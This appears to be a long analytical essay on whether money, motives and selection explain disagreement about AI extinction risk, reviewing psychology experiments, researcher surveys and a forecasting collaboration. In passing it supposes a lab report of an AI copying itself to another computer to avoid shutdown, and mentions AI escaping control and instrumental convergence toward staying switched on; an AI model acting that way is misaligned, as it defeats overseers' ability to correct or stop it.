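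The best evidence for a lasting effect comes from Massey and colleagues (2011), who asked American football fans for predictions every week of the 2008 season. The researchers rewarded accuracy and the fans saw how each game turned out, yet the fans remained too hopeful about their favourite teams, and the bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks. Experience can help people tell strong teams from weak ones, but it also gives them more reasons to believe what they want to believe. Veterans of the AI debate could have the same problem, since years of reading give them more arguments on both sides.

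### The dispute over "unrealistic optimism"

Many psychologists have held that people are unrealistically optimistic, on the grounds that they think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. A typical study asks people to compare their risk of an illness with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher). The answers should average zero, since the average of everyone's risk is the average risk, but their average is usually negative.

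Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that unbiased people could produce the same result for purely statistical reasons. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain develop. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, and the rest cautiously circle −1. The average is

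0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. For the answers to average zero, the unlucky 6% would have to choose a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, and the scale stops at 3. Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to include too few of the unlucky minority than too many.

Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that avoided these faults and found no optimism. In one, they put six counters in a bag, one of them red, and asked people on a London campus how likely a player was to draw the red one at least once in four tries, returning the counter each time. The average answer was 46% when drawing the red counter would cost the player £5, and 37% when it would cost nothing. The correct answer is 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, so the people considering a loss were more worried and closer to the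 truth. An improved version did not find the same overall difference, but people in it thought a loss more likely for themselves than for someone else.

This research gives little support to accusers on either side. Those who accuse AI optimists of unrealistic optimism rely on a disputed finding about how people compare their own luck with that of others, but human extinction would happen to everybody. Critics of the pessimists could cite the finding that people sometimes judged harmful outcomes likelier than harmless ones, but that effect was inconsistent, and the participants were judging simple games and imaginary accidents.

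### Separating motives from earlier beliefs

Political experiments seem closer to the AI debate, because people have strong loyalties and the evidence is complicated. Researchers commonly use one of two designs. In the first, they give everyone the same description of a study's methods but tell half the participants that it reached a welcome conclusion and the other half that it reached an unwelcome one. In the second, they attribute the same information to either the participant's own party or the other party. If people prefer the welcome conclusion or the information from their own party, researchers often infer that politics has distorted their reasoning.

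*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) argues that neither design isolates a motive. Changing a study's conclusion also changes how well it fits what the reader already believes. If a thermometer in your living room reads 60 degrees Celsius, you will suspect the thermometer even if you don't care what the temperature is. Similarly, someone who sincerely thinks her party has better judgement learns something from its endorsement. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because the treatment changes the motive and the information together. Likewise, if an AI optimist and a pessimist read about an alarming experiment and only the pessimist believes it, their different reactions don't show that either of them is reasoning from a wish.

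Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, avoided much of the difficulty by varying the order in which participants received information. Someone who follows the evidence should end up with the same belief whatever the order. But if party loyalty distorts how people read arguments, learning which party supports a proposal should have more effect before they read the arguments than afterwards. In the first study, an endorsement from the participant's own party influenced voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in the proposal's favour. The order made no difference, though, so there was no sign that loyalty had distorted how participants read the arguments.

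In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. Among those who learned their side only after reading the information, an intention to vote for the proposal was about 7% more common in people who had to defend it than in people who had to oppose it. The difference was nearly 12% among those who knew their side from the start, so having a case to make seems to have changed how they read the information. Little and Nunnari tentatively suggest that activists and politicians may therefore be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters.

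Many of the best-known people in the AI debate argue for one side in public, whether they run AI companies or campaign against them. The second study is therefore more relevant to them than any card game. However, most of them chose a side because they already believed in it, so the study can't show how much of their belief comes from arguing.

Some accusers add that clever people are especially good at fooling themselves. In *Bayesian or biased?*, the same three researchers who criticised the political experiments tested a version of this idea by comparing people's beliefs after new information with those an unbiased person would have reached. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the unbiased answer. The finding concerns political beliefs, but it counts against treating an AI researcher's intelligence as a sign of self-deception.

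### Money and published research

The strongest evidence about financial interests comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funding. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 in every 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, about 76 in every 100 company-funded studies would.

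The conclusions of company-funded studies also agreed with their results less often, with a ratio of 0.83, which suggests that some of the slant comes from how researchers describe their findings. Yet these studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Cochrane attributes the favourable results to an industry bias that the standard checks miss. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also pay for trials mainly when it has good reason to expect success, which would make favourable results more common without any bias.

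The ratios measure what studies report, which can be slanted even when no researcher's beliefs are. The ratios also don't justify throwing out sponsored research. Even if funding caused the whole difference in the example above, 60 of the 76 favourable studies would have been favourable anyway.

In the AI debate, this evidence is most relevant to the safety tests that companies run on their own products. A company can choose which tests to publish and how to describe them, so readers should check whether the conclusion follows from the results. They should do the same with research from organisations that raise money by warning about AI, although Cochrane did not study groups of that kind. The medical ratios are almost no help in estimating how far owning shares lowers an employee's private p(doom).

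### Wanted and expected AI outcomes

A more direct approach is to ask the same people how likely an AI development is and how much they would welcome it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) did this with 1,100 people in Germany, each of whom rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. If people mostly expected what they wanted, they should have rated the statements they liked best as the most likely.

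Across the 71 statements, the correlation between how welcome people found a development and how likely they thought it was came to 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two ratings rose together perfectly.) People disliked the idea of criminals misusing AI more than any other development on the list, and they rated it the second most likely, after self-driving cars. They thought it least likely that AI would help people have better relationships.

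Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. This time they averaged each person's answers and compared people with one another. Among the public, the correlation between how likely people thought the developments were and how favourably they viewed them was again close to zero, at 0.04. Among the experts it was 0.39, so those who viewed the developments more favourably also tended to think them more likely. This correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in the experts' average likelihood ratings.

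Wishful thinking among experts would produce this pattern, but this is the same kind of evidence as the predictions of Roosevelt's supporters. An expert whose own research is going well may have good reason both to expect more from AI and to like what she sees. People who think a technology is promising are also more likely to make a career of it. And because each expert rated only 15 statements, some may by chance have been given developments that were both likely and pleasant.

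We also can't infer much about p(doom) from the correlation, because it combines dozens of developments, from AI that tells jokes to AI that destroys humanity, and an expert can expect most of them without thinking any of them safe. Compared with the public, the experts thought it more likely that AI would improve people's health and less likely that it would destroy humanity or escape human control. But they also thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people, which few of them would have wished for. To test whether optimists' estimates are wishful, a researcher would have to give similar experts different stakes in AI's safety and see whether their estimates of the chance of catastrophe diverged.

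### What carries over to long-range judgements about AI

Wishes probably affect probability estimates more in the AI debate than in games of chance, where the effect was near zero. The participants in those studies knew the true odds or could work them out, and they would soon see the result. Someone who gives a p(doom) for the next thirty years has neither constraint. The evidence on AI risk is also large and ambiguous enough for an intelligent person to build a respectable case for a wide range of answers, so the limit Kunda described is loose here. The most relevant findings are therefore that wishes affect which evidence people think of, and that taking a side affects how they read it.

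The difference in stakes is harder to allow for, because no participant's career or fortune depended on the colour of a bead. Larger stakes might increase the bias, but they also give people more reason to get the answer right, at least when a mistake would hurt them personally. An executive who owns shares in an AI company, for example, would die in an AI catastrophe along with everyone else. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

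These experiments give some idea of the size of the effect. The dart throwers' loyalty moved their estimates by 3 to 10 percentage points. A shift of that size would matter to someone whose p(doom) is 5%, but it could not explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. An accuser who attributes that gap to motive must assume an effect far larger than researchers have usually measured. Small biases could build up over years of selective reading, but the football fans' bias did not grow over a season, and none of these experiments followed people for decades.

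### What finding a motive adds

Suppose that 80% of the people who are mistaken about AI risk have some motive for their view, such as pay, standing or hope. Suppose that 70% of the people who are right about it have one too. These figures are invented, but with motives so common, both should be high. The likelihood ratio is

0.80 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1.14

If a reader thinks an optimist is as likely to be wrong as right, learning that the optimist has a motive should raise the probability that he is wrong from 50% to about 53%. The same goes for a pessimist. The motive seems more important than this because accusers notice the motives of people they disagree with and rarely count those of people they think are right.

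Inferring a wish from an opinion is no more informative. Suppose, in line with the small effect in the more realistic experiments, that 58% of people who badly want AI to be safe give a lower-than-average p(doom), compared with 50% of everyone else. A lower-than-average p(doom) would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.16, which would raise the probability that the speaker badly wants AI to be safe from 50% to about 54%.

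To do better, the accuser needs evidence of something that is much more common among mistaken people than among those who are right. He might show, for example, that a person accepted a weak study when it suited her and rejected an equally good one when it did not. If 40% of mistaken people had done this and only 10% of those who were right, the ratio would be 4, and the probability that she is mistaken would rise from 50% to 80%. He can also roughly check the 70% figure for a particular motive by listing the people he agrees with and counting how many have it.

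## Who joins each camp, who answers surveys and who gets heard

Suppose 1,000 graduates could all work in AI. Half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and half put it at 20%. A large AI company offers every one of them a job. In the calm half, 400 accept, but only 200 in the worried half do, so the average estimate among the company's hires is 8%. A small safety organisation then hires 25 calm graduates and 100 worried ones from those who are left, and their average is about 16%.

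The safety staff now look twice as worried as the company's staff, yet nobody has changed their mind. An accuser who saw only the two averages might conclude that shares had made the company's employees complacent, or that their colleagues' approval had made the safety staff alarmed. The numbers are invented, but people do choose jobs partly by what they believe. Because careers in AI aren't assigned at random, as prizes are in experiments, a gap between two groups is weak evidence of bias until someone has worked out how much of it existed before the groups formed.

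### Researchers in companies and universities

If salaries and shares push estimates of the danger down, researchers in industry should give lower figures than academics. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues took part. AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run results for humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Each person also answered one of three questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

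AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote to defend the survey's methods, reports that the median was at least 5% in both industry and academia. This counts somewhat against the claim that people in industry call AI safe because it pays them. But most people answer in round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% even if many more people in one of them say 20%. Selection can also hide a bias. Some worried people join AI companies hoping to make them safer, and if owning shares then lowered their estimates, the two effects could cancel out.

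A larger survey did find a difference between sectors. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers whom a team at University College London contacted in 2024. Those who worked in firms agreed more often that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. The salary explanation predicts this difference, but it could also arise because people who think the public worries too much are more willing to work for a firm. The statement also covers every kind of AI risk, from fraud to lost jobs.

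The same researchers also wrote down their biggest worry about AI. Environmental harm came up in about 2% of answers from universities and research organisations and almost never in answers from firms, which might reflect loyalty to companies that build data centres. But people in firms were more likely than the others to name hype (7% against 4%) and the effect on jobs (9% against 7%), which are also unflattering subjects for their employers.

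### A gap smaller than its margin of error

Severin Field asked more directly about catastrophe in the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The 111 respondents, who had training or experience in machine learning, rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average ratings for six of the statements are below.

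| Statement | Academics | Industry staff | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
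| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

On whether people overstate the risks, industry staff score 0.30 higher than academics, which is the direction an accuser would expect. To judge a gap like this we need to know how many people produced it. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit 57, 14 and 8 people out of 86, so it seems that not all 111 stated their occupation. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, was 1.19. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how far luck in who happened to answer would typically move it, is therefore

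1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/57) ≈ 0.35

The gap between industry staff and academics is smaller than its standard error. Industry staff could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 points less dismissive than academics to a full point more dismissive. The result doesn't rule out bias in the industry either, because a survey with 14 industry staff can reliably detect only differences of about one point or more.

The other statements don't strengthen the accuser's case, because industry staff gave the more dismissive answers to the first three statements in the table and academics gave the more dismissive answers to the last three. Reporting only the first row could make industry look complacent, while reporting only the last could make it look more committed to safety than the universities.

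The safety researchers scored 1.57 on the first statement, 1.70 below the academics. That gap is more than three times the standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. But critics who think safety researchers gain standing from alarm would predict this result, and so would anyone who thinks worried people choose safety work. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety, and few people who think the danger is imaginary would apply.

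### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Field also asked people how well they knew certain AI safety ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among people less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 41% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well.

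Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. Such scepticism would be plain error. A pessimist might go further and suspect that sceptics avoid the subject, as Gowers admits he once did. But worried people also have more reason to read about the danger, so their concern may have come first. A correlation of −0.23 also accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and some of that may come from the safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their job.

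In a small experiment within the survey, Field gave each participant one of four short texts at random. One was Stuart Russell's summary of the worry about AI, and another was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If sceptics merely lacked the arguments, Russell's text should have reduced their scepticism more than the news article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were too small to distinguish from chance. But participants read for only a few minutes, and people who have held a view for years may need much more than that to change it.

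### Who answers a survey about extinction

Suppose that 200 in every 1,000 AI researchers are worried about extinction. If 30% of the worried researchers answer a survey, but only about 11% of the others do, the survey will get replies from 60 worried researchers and about 90 unworried ones. The response rate is 15%, and 40% of the respondents are worried, which is twice the true share. This is called non-response bias, and it occurs when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't.

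The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, so critics have good reason to ask whether something like this happened. To try to prevent it, the organisers offered each person $50, sent several reminders, and described the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". They also checked whether people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Few did, since 95% of those who answered any question got to the end.

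AI Impacts' best check was to look separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to have filled in a survey because of it, so the 5% figure did not come from keen pessimists answering in large numbers.

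This check does not rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics may refuse to take part. For example, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many seemed to him to come from a "doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to the instruction to assume that machines will surpass people at everything.

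We can estimate how much such refusals might matter. In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. If all of them were sceptics who would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share of people giving 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median would drop just below 5%. That is close to the worst case for people who saw the questions, and many of them probably left because they were busy.

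More than four-fifths of the people with working addresses never opened the survey. They can't have objected to questions they hadn't seen, but some may have recognised AI Impacts or remembered an earlier round. In 2024 the organisers asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Twelve replied, and two of them said they disliked the effects they expected such research to have. Based on those replies, opinion could explain something like 10% of refusals, though Grace thinks this unlikely. Even if that figure were right, and all of those people would have answered below 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change. But twelve volunteers are a very small and self-selected sample of people who avoid surveys.

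Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered. They may have been busier, or some may not have wanted to embarrass an employer. The second reason would weaken the comparison between industry and academia. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. This fits a guess by Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her own invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people with fewer emails. But seniority made little difference to how people answered the question about bad outcomes. People in Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates gave higher estimates of the risk, so a sample that represented Asia better might have been slightly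 more worried.

Some criticisms concern the questions and would apply even if everybody had answered. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The answers give some support to this complaint. People asked for the chance that humans would lose control of AI and that this would cause extinction or something similar gave a median of 10%. Others, picked at random from the same pool, were asked for the chance that AI would cause such an outcome in any way, and their median was 5%. The broader possibility can't be less likely than the narrower one, so the 5% is a rough indication of concern rather than a measurement.

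O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. When they asked respondents for their single greatest worry, only about 3% named existential risk. Far more named misinformation or various kinds of misuse. The two surveys measured different things, so this result is compatible with the 5% median. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day. O'Donovan's team paid nobody and analysed answers from about 4% of the people they had invited, so their result is at least as open to non-response bias as the 5% median.

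The survey's funding also raises the question of motive. AI Impacts received money for it from Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on existential risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to respondents to reduce bias. Spending $100,000 to make a survey more representative would be odd for someone trying to rig it. But funders can influence a field without rigging surveys. If they prefer to support people who think extinction is worth asking about, the largest surveys will ask about it.

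AI Impacts has since reported on another round, the 2024 survey, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The paper's full title sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Samples of people who were already interested

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety gave their estimates before a private gathering on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the typical figure among AI researchers. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Almost nobody who thought the risk negligible would have become a leader in the field, so the median is very weak evidence of what a well-informed person would conclude.

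A critic of the exercise said that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook, recommended memos arguing for certain priorities, and then reported those priorities as the view of the field's leaders. An organiser replied that some selection was fair for an event on existential risk and that the guests' own votes had decided which memos became prominent. The organisers also published answers only from people who agreed to have them published. Even so, the median is far below the 95% or more given by Yudkowsky and Soares, so a reader who takes those two as typical of the safety world will overestimate how alarmed it is.

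An audience at Harvard shows how large this kind of selection can be. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people who came to hear Soares speak about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40–60% band before the event and the 60–80% band afterwards.

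Most of the worry recorded in the second poll predated Soares's talk. His listeners' average answer was already about 50% before he spoke, and it rose by about 6 percentage points. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16%, about 34 points below the audience's starting average. Who chose to attend doesn't explain that whole gap, because the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. The 6-point rise may also be too high, since 40 people answered only the first poll and may have left unpersuaded.

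The Harvard poll also complicates Field's finding about familiarity. People in the audience who had read a lot about the danger were no more worried beforehand than those who had read little. One explanation is that the talk's alarming title attracted people who were worried, well read or both, while people who were neither stayed at home. Their absence could hide a connection between knowledge and concern that exists in the wider population.

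### What departures reveal

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the agreements became public, OpenAI dropped the threat to take away the shares, and he kept them. His refusal is still strong evidence that he meant what he said, because he thought at the time that he would lose the money.

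Kokotajlo's case is weaker evidence about bias. He had worked on AI forecasts before he joined OpenAI, including some for AI Impacts, so his worry did not begin there. His case shows that a person can stay worried despite a large financial stake, but not how many of his colleagues arrived equally worried and gradually became less so. It also doesn't rule out other motives, since a person who gives up a fortune for a cause will win a lot of respect from those who share it.

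Departures also change the group that stays behind. If half of the worried employees resign from the imaginary company with 400 calm employees and 200 worried ones, the average estimate among its staff falls from 8% to 5.6%. An outsider who surveyed the company every year would see its staff becoming more relaxed about the danger and might attribute this to the rising value of their shares, although none of them had changed their minds. Coxon and Benton have both left Anthropic, and Bengio urges other safety-minded researchers in his open letter to leave the leading companies. Surveys will show calmer staff at those companies as more people follow his advice.

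The same thing happens at safety organisations, but it gets less attention. A researcher who comes to think the danger is small has little reason to stay in a job devoted to preventing it. She will probably find other work, and newspapers rarely report such resignations.

### The least worried builder

Selection affects companies as well as people. Suppose that ten companies are each deciding whether to build a dangerous technology, and the true chance of disaster is 20%. None is biased, but the question is hard, so their estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each company will go ahead if its estimate is below 10%.

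If the estimates follow a bell curve, any single company has about an 11% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is

1 − 0.894¹⁰ ≈ 67%

In this example, the companies that build will on average put the risk at about 6%, less than a third of its true size. They are the ones whose honest mistakes happened to be reassuring, but an observer who saw them all underestimate the danger would naturally suspect that profit had clouded their judgement. When many people can each act on their own, the one who is most optimistic about the action tends to decide for everybody, a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse.

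The curse gives a reason to distrust a builder's low estimate of the risk that has nothing to do with money, so it would apply equally to a charity. But it describes the AI industry imperfectly, because companies can read one another's research and correct their mistakes, and some people, such as Amodei, build AI while giving a high estimate.

A similar effect applies to warnings. Anyone can publish an alarming estimate, so among thousands of unbiased people who study a danger, the first and loudest to warn of it will tend to be those who overestimated it. A journalist who wants a striking quotation will also prefer someone who says 99% to someone who says 5% and isn't sure.

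Most AI researchers seem to hold mixed views. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. People with such mixed views are hard to recruit for a television debate, so the debate the public hears is more polarised than opinion in the field.

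### Why the critics who write are unusual

People who worry about AI risk have more reason to join the debate than people who don't, just as someone who believes a bridge is about to collapse will stop traffic, while someone who believes it is sound will drive across. People would stay to reassure drivers only if they owned the bridge or disliked the person giving the warning.

Some sceptics argue that people who think AI may kill everybody have an obvious reason to write about it, give money and prepare answers to objections, while people who read the same arguments and find them weak usually go back to work. On this view, those who publish criticism tend to have some further reason, such as anger at the movement, political hostility, a business to protect or the pleasure of mocking strange ideas. Their articles will often be ruder and less careful than the typical sceptic's reasoning, so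 the pessimists will seem to have won.

If this is right, an accuser who studies published optimists will find that an unusually large share of them have some motive, because people without one seldom wrote anything. That doesn't show that motives produce optimism. It would also mean that a reader who compares the best writing on each side is comparing professionals with people who mostly write in their spare time, and should ask how good the sceptical case would be if as many people worked on it full time.

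The argument has limits. It can't show that the sceptics are right, because it would apply whether or not AI is dangerous. People who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer were also more motivated than the people who doubted them, and the warnings were correct. Money also doesn't reliably improve criticism. Fossil fuel companies, for example, paid for a lot of polished material casting doubt on climate change. Many early writers on AI risk did careful work that brought them neither pay nor respect, which suggests that some people will study a question thoroughly out of curiosity alone.

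The imbalance has also shrunk. Narayanan and Kapoor have set out an optimistic view at length, as have the founders of Mechanize. Companies that expect to lose money from regulation now have a strong reason to pay for arguments against it, and opponents of regulation already fund political campaigns. As that money arrives, readers will find more optimistic writing, and it will be better written, but its abundance will be no better a guide to the truth than its earlier scarcity was. A fairer approach is to choose people without regard to their opinions, pay them to study the arguments and ask what they conclude.

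### How to tell selection from bias

The best evidence would be a record of what the same people believed before they acquired a stake, while they had it and after they gave it up, because selection and bias would show up differently at each point.

| When researchers ask | If selection explains the gap | If the stake biases people |
|---|---|---|
| Before joining | Recruits already differ from similar people who go elsewhere | Recruits and similar people give the same estimates |
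| After some years in the job | The gap is about the same size | The gap has grown |
| After leaving or selling the shares | Estimates stay where they were | Estimates move back towards those of other people |

Both effects can occur together, and the records would show how much each contributes. Suppose that 100 recruits to an AI company put the risk at 10% on average when they join, while 100 people who turned down the same offer put it at 15%. Four years later, the averages are 6% and 14%. The gap has grown from 5 percentage points to 8, so an accuser could plausibly attribute at most 3 points to working there.

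Even those 3 points may not come from the shares. Employees see research that outsiders don't, and it may have reassured them for good reasons. They also spend every day with colleagues who think the work is worth doing. To isolate the effect of money, a researcher could compare people who do the same job on the same team but have very different stakes, for instance because one joined a year earlier, when the shares were much cheaper. They see the same evidence, so if those with larger stakes consistently give lower estimates, money becomes a much better explanation.

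Vesting schedules offer another way to test whether owning shares lowers employees' estimates of AI risk. AI companies usually grant shares that employees come to own in stages over several years, and an employee who leaves early loses the rest. The dates are fixed in advance and don't depend on how dangerous AI is. If employees' estimates tend to rise soon after they receive and sell their shares, new evidence about AI is an unlikely cause, particularly if different employees sell in different months. If their estimates don't change, that would be evidence against the shares having lowered them, though a habit of thought might outlast the financial stake that created it.

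Safety organisations offer an equally good opportunity to test whether joining a camp changes people's views. Fellowships turn away many applicants, and those who narrowly miss a place probably resemble those who narrowly get one, including in how worried they are. A fellowship could ask every applicant for a p(doom) when they apply and again two years later. If those who narrowly got in had become much more worried than those who narrowly missed out, something about joining would have caused the difference, whether better knowledge of the arguments or the company of alarmed colleagues. If both groups had changed by the same amount, critics who say that safety work makes people more alarmed would need other evidence.

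Such a study has to keep following people who leave, or departures will distort its results as they distort a company's average. The answers also have to be private, or employees may give the figure their employer or friends want to hear. AI Impacts, Field and the London team each surveyed people at one point in their careers, and the Harvard poll followed its audience for a single evening. For now, the only long records come from people such as Bengio and Barnett, who published their opinions years before anyone questioned their motives, and people who publish their opinions are an unusual group.

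## Whether the two sides simply read the evidence differently

Suppose Anna puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.1%. Neither has any stake in the answer. A laboratory then reports that an AI system copied itself to another computer to avoid being shut down. Both think such a report is four times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't, so each should multiply their odds by four. Anna's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. Ben's go from 1:999 to 4:999, or about 0.4%.

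Anna and Ben read the same report, agreed on what it meant and updated correctly, yet the gap between their estimates grew from about 20 percentage points to about 50. The whole difference comes from their priors, the estimates they held before reading it. Four more independent reports of the same strength would take Ben to about 51% and Anna above 99%. Enough evidence can therefore overcome different priors, but only if both people accept it.

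They might also disagree about what a piece of evidence means. If a company cancels a launch after finding a dangerous flaw, Anna may conclude that such flaws are common, while Ben may conclude that companies catch them in time. Her estimate of the risk goes up and his goes down, although neither has treated the news unfairly.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study that people who disagree carry out together to find what divides them. Its 22 participants disagreed about AI risk almost as much as Anna and Ben do. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. Open Philanthropy recommended a $150,000 grant for the project, and its staff suggested some of the participants who were worried about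 AI risk.

In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the 11 sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine of them were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject and knew it well. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance above 10%.

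The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most cruxes were questions that events would settle by 2030. Participants also argued on an online forum. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

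| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 (median) | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (median) | 90% | 88% |
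| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future (median) | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years (median) | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged, and some participants changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to their discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because they had learned from the news that governments and the public had begun to respond to the danger. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error.

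An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. That leaves out an AI takeover in which many people survive. One reader of the institute's summary said the definition covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. But the two sides also differed widely on the question about 60% of people dying, so the strict definition can't explain most of the disagreement.

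### The explanations that the researchers tested

Rosenberg and colleagues first considered whether the two groups had misunderstood each other. They found moderate evidence against this, because each side could list the other's main arguments. The sceptics knew, for example, that the concerned group expected rapid progress and thought nobody knew how to control very capable AI. Field's survey had suggested that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Neither that explanation nor the charge that sceptics avoided the subject out of dread fits people who spent 80 hours on it.

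Both sides agreed that the sceptics' case relied on the number of things that would have to go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned group argued that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, but a reader noticed that the sceptics' summaries left this out. If survival is the default, each extra step in a story of catastrophe makes it less likely, whereas each extra safeguard people need makes survival less likely if the default is catastrophe. The two groups may therefore have understood each other's arguments and still disagreed about which outcome is the default.

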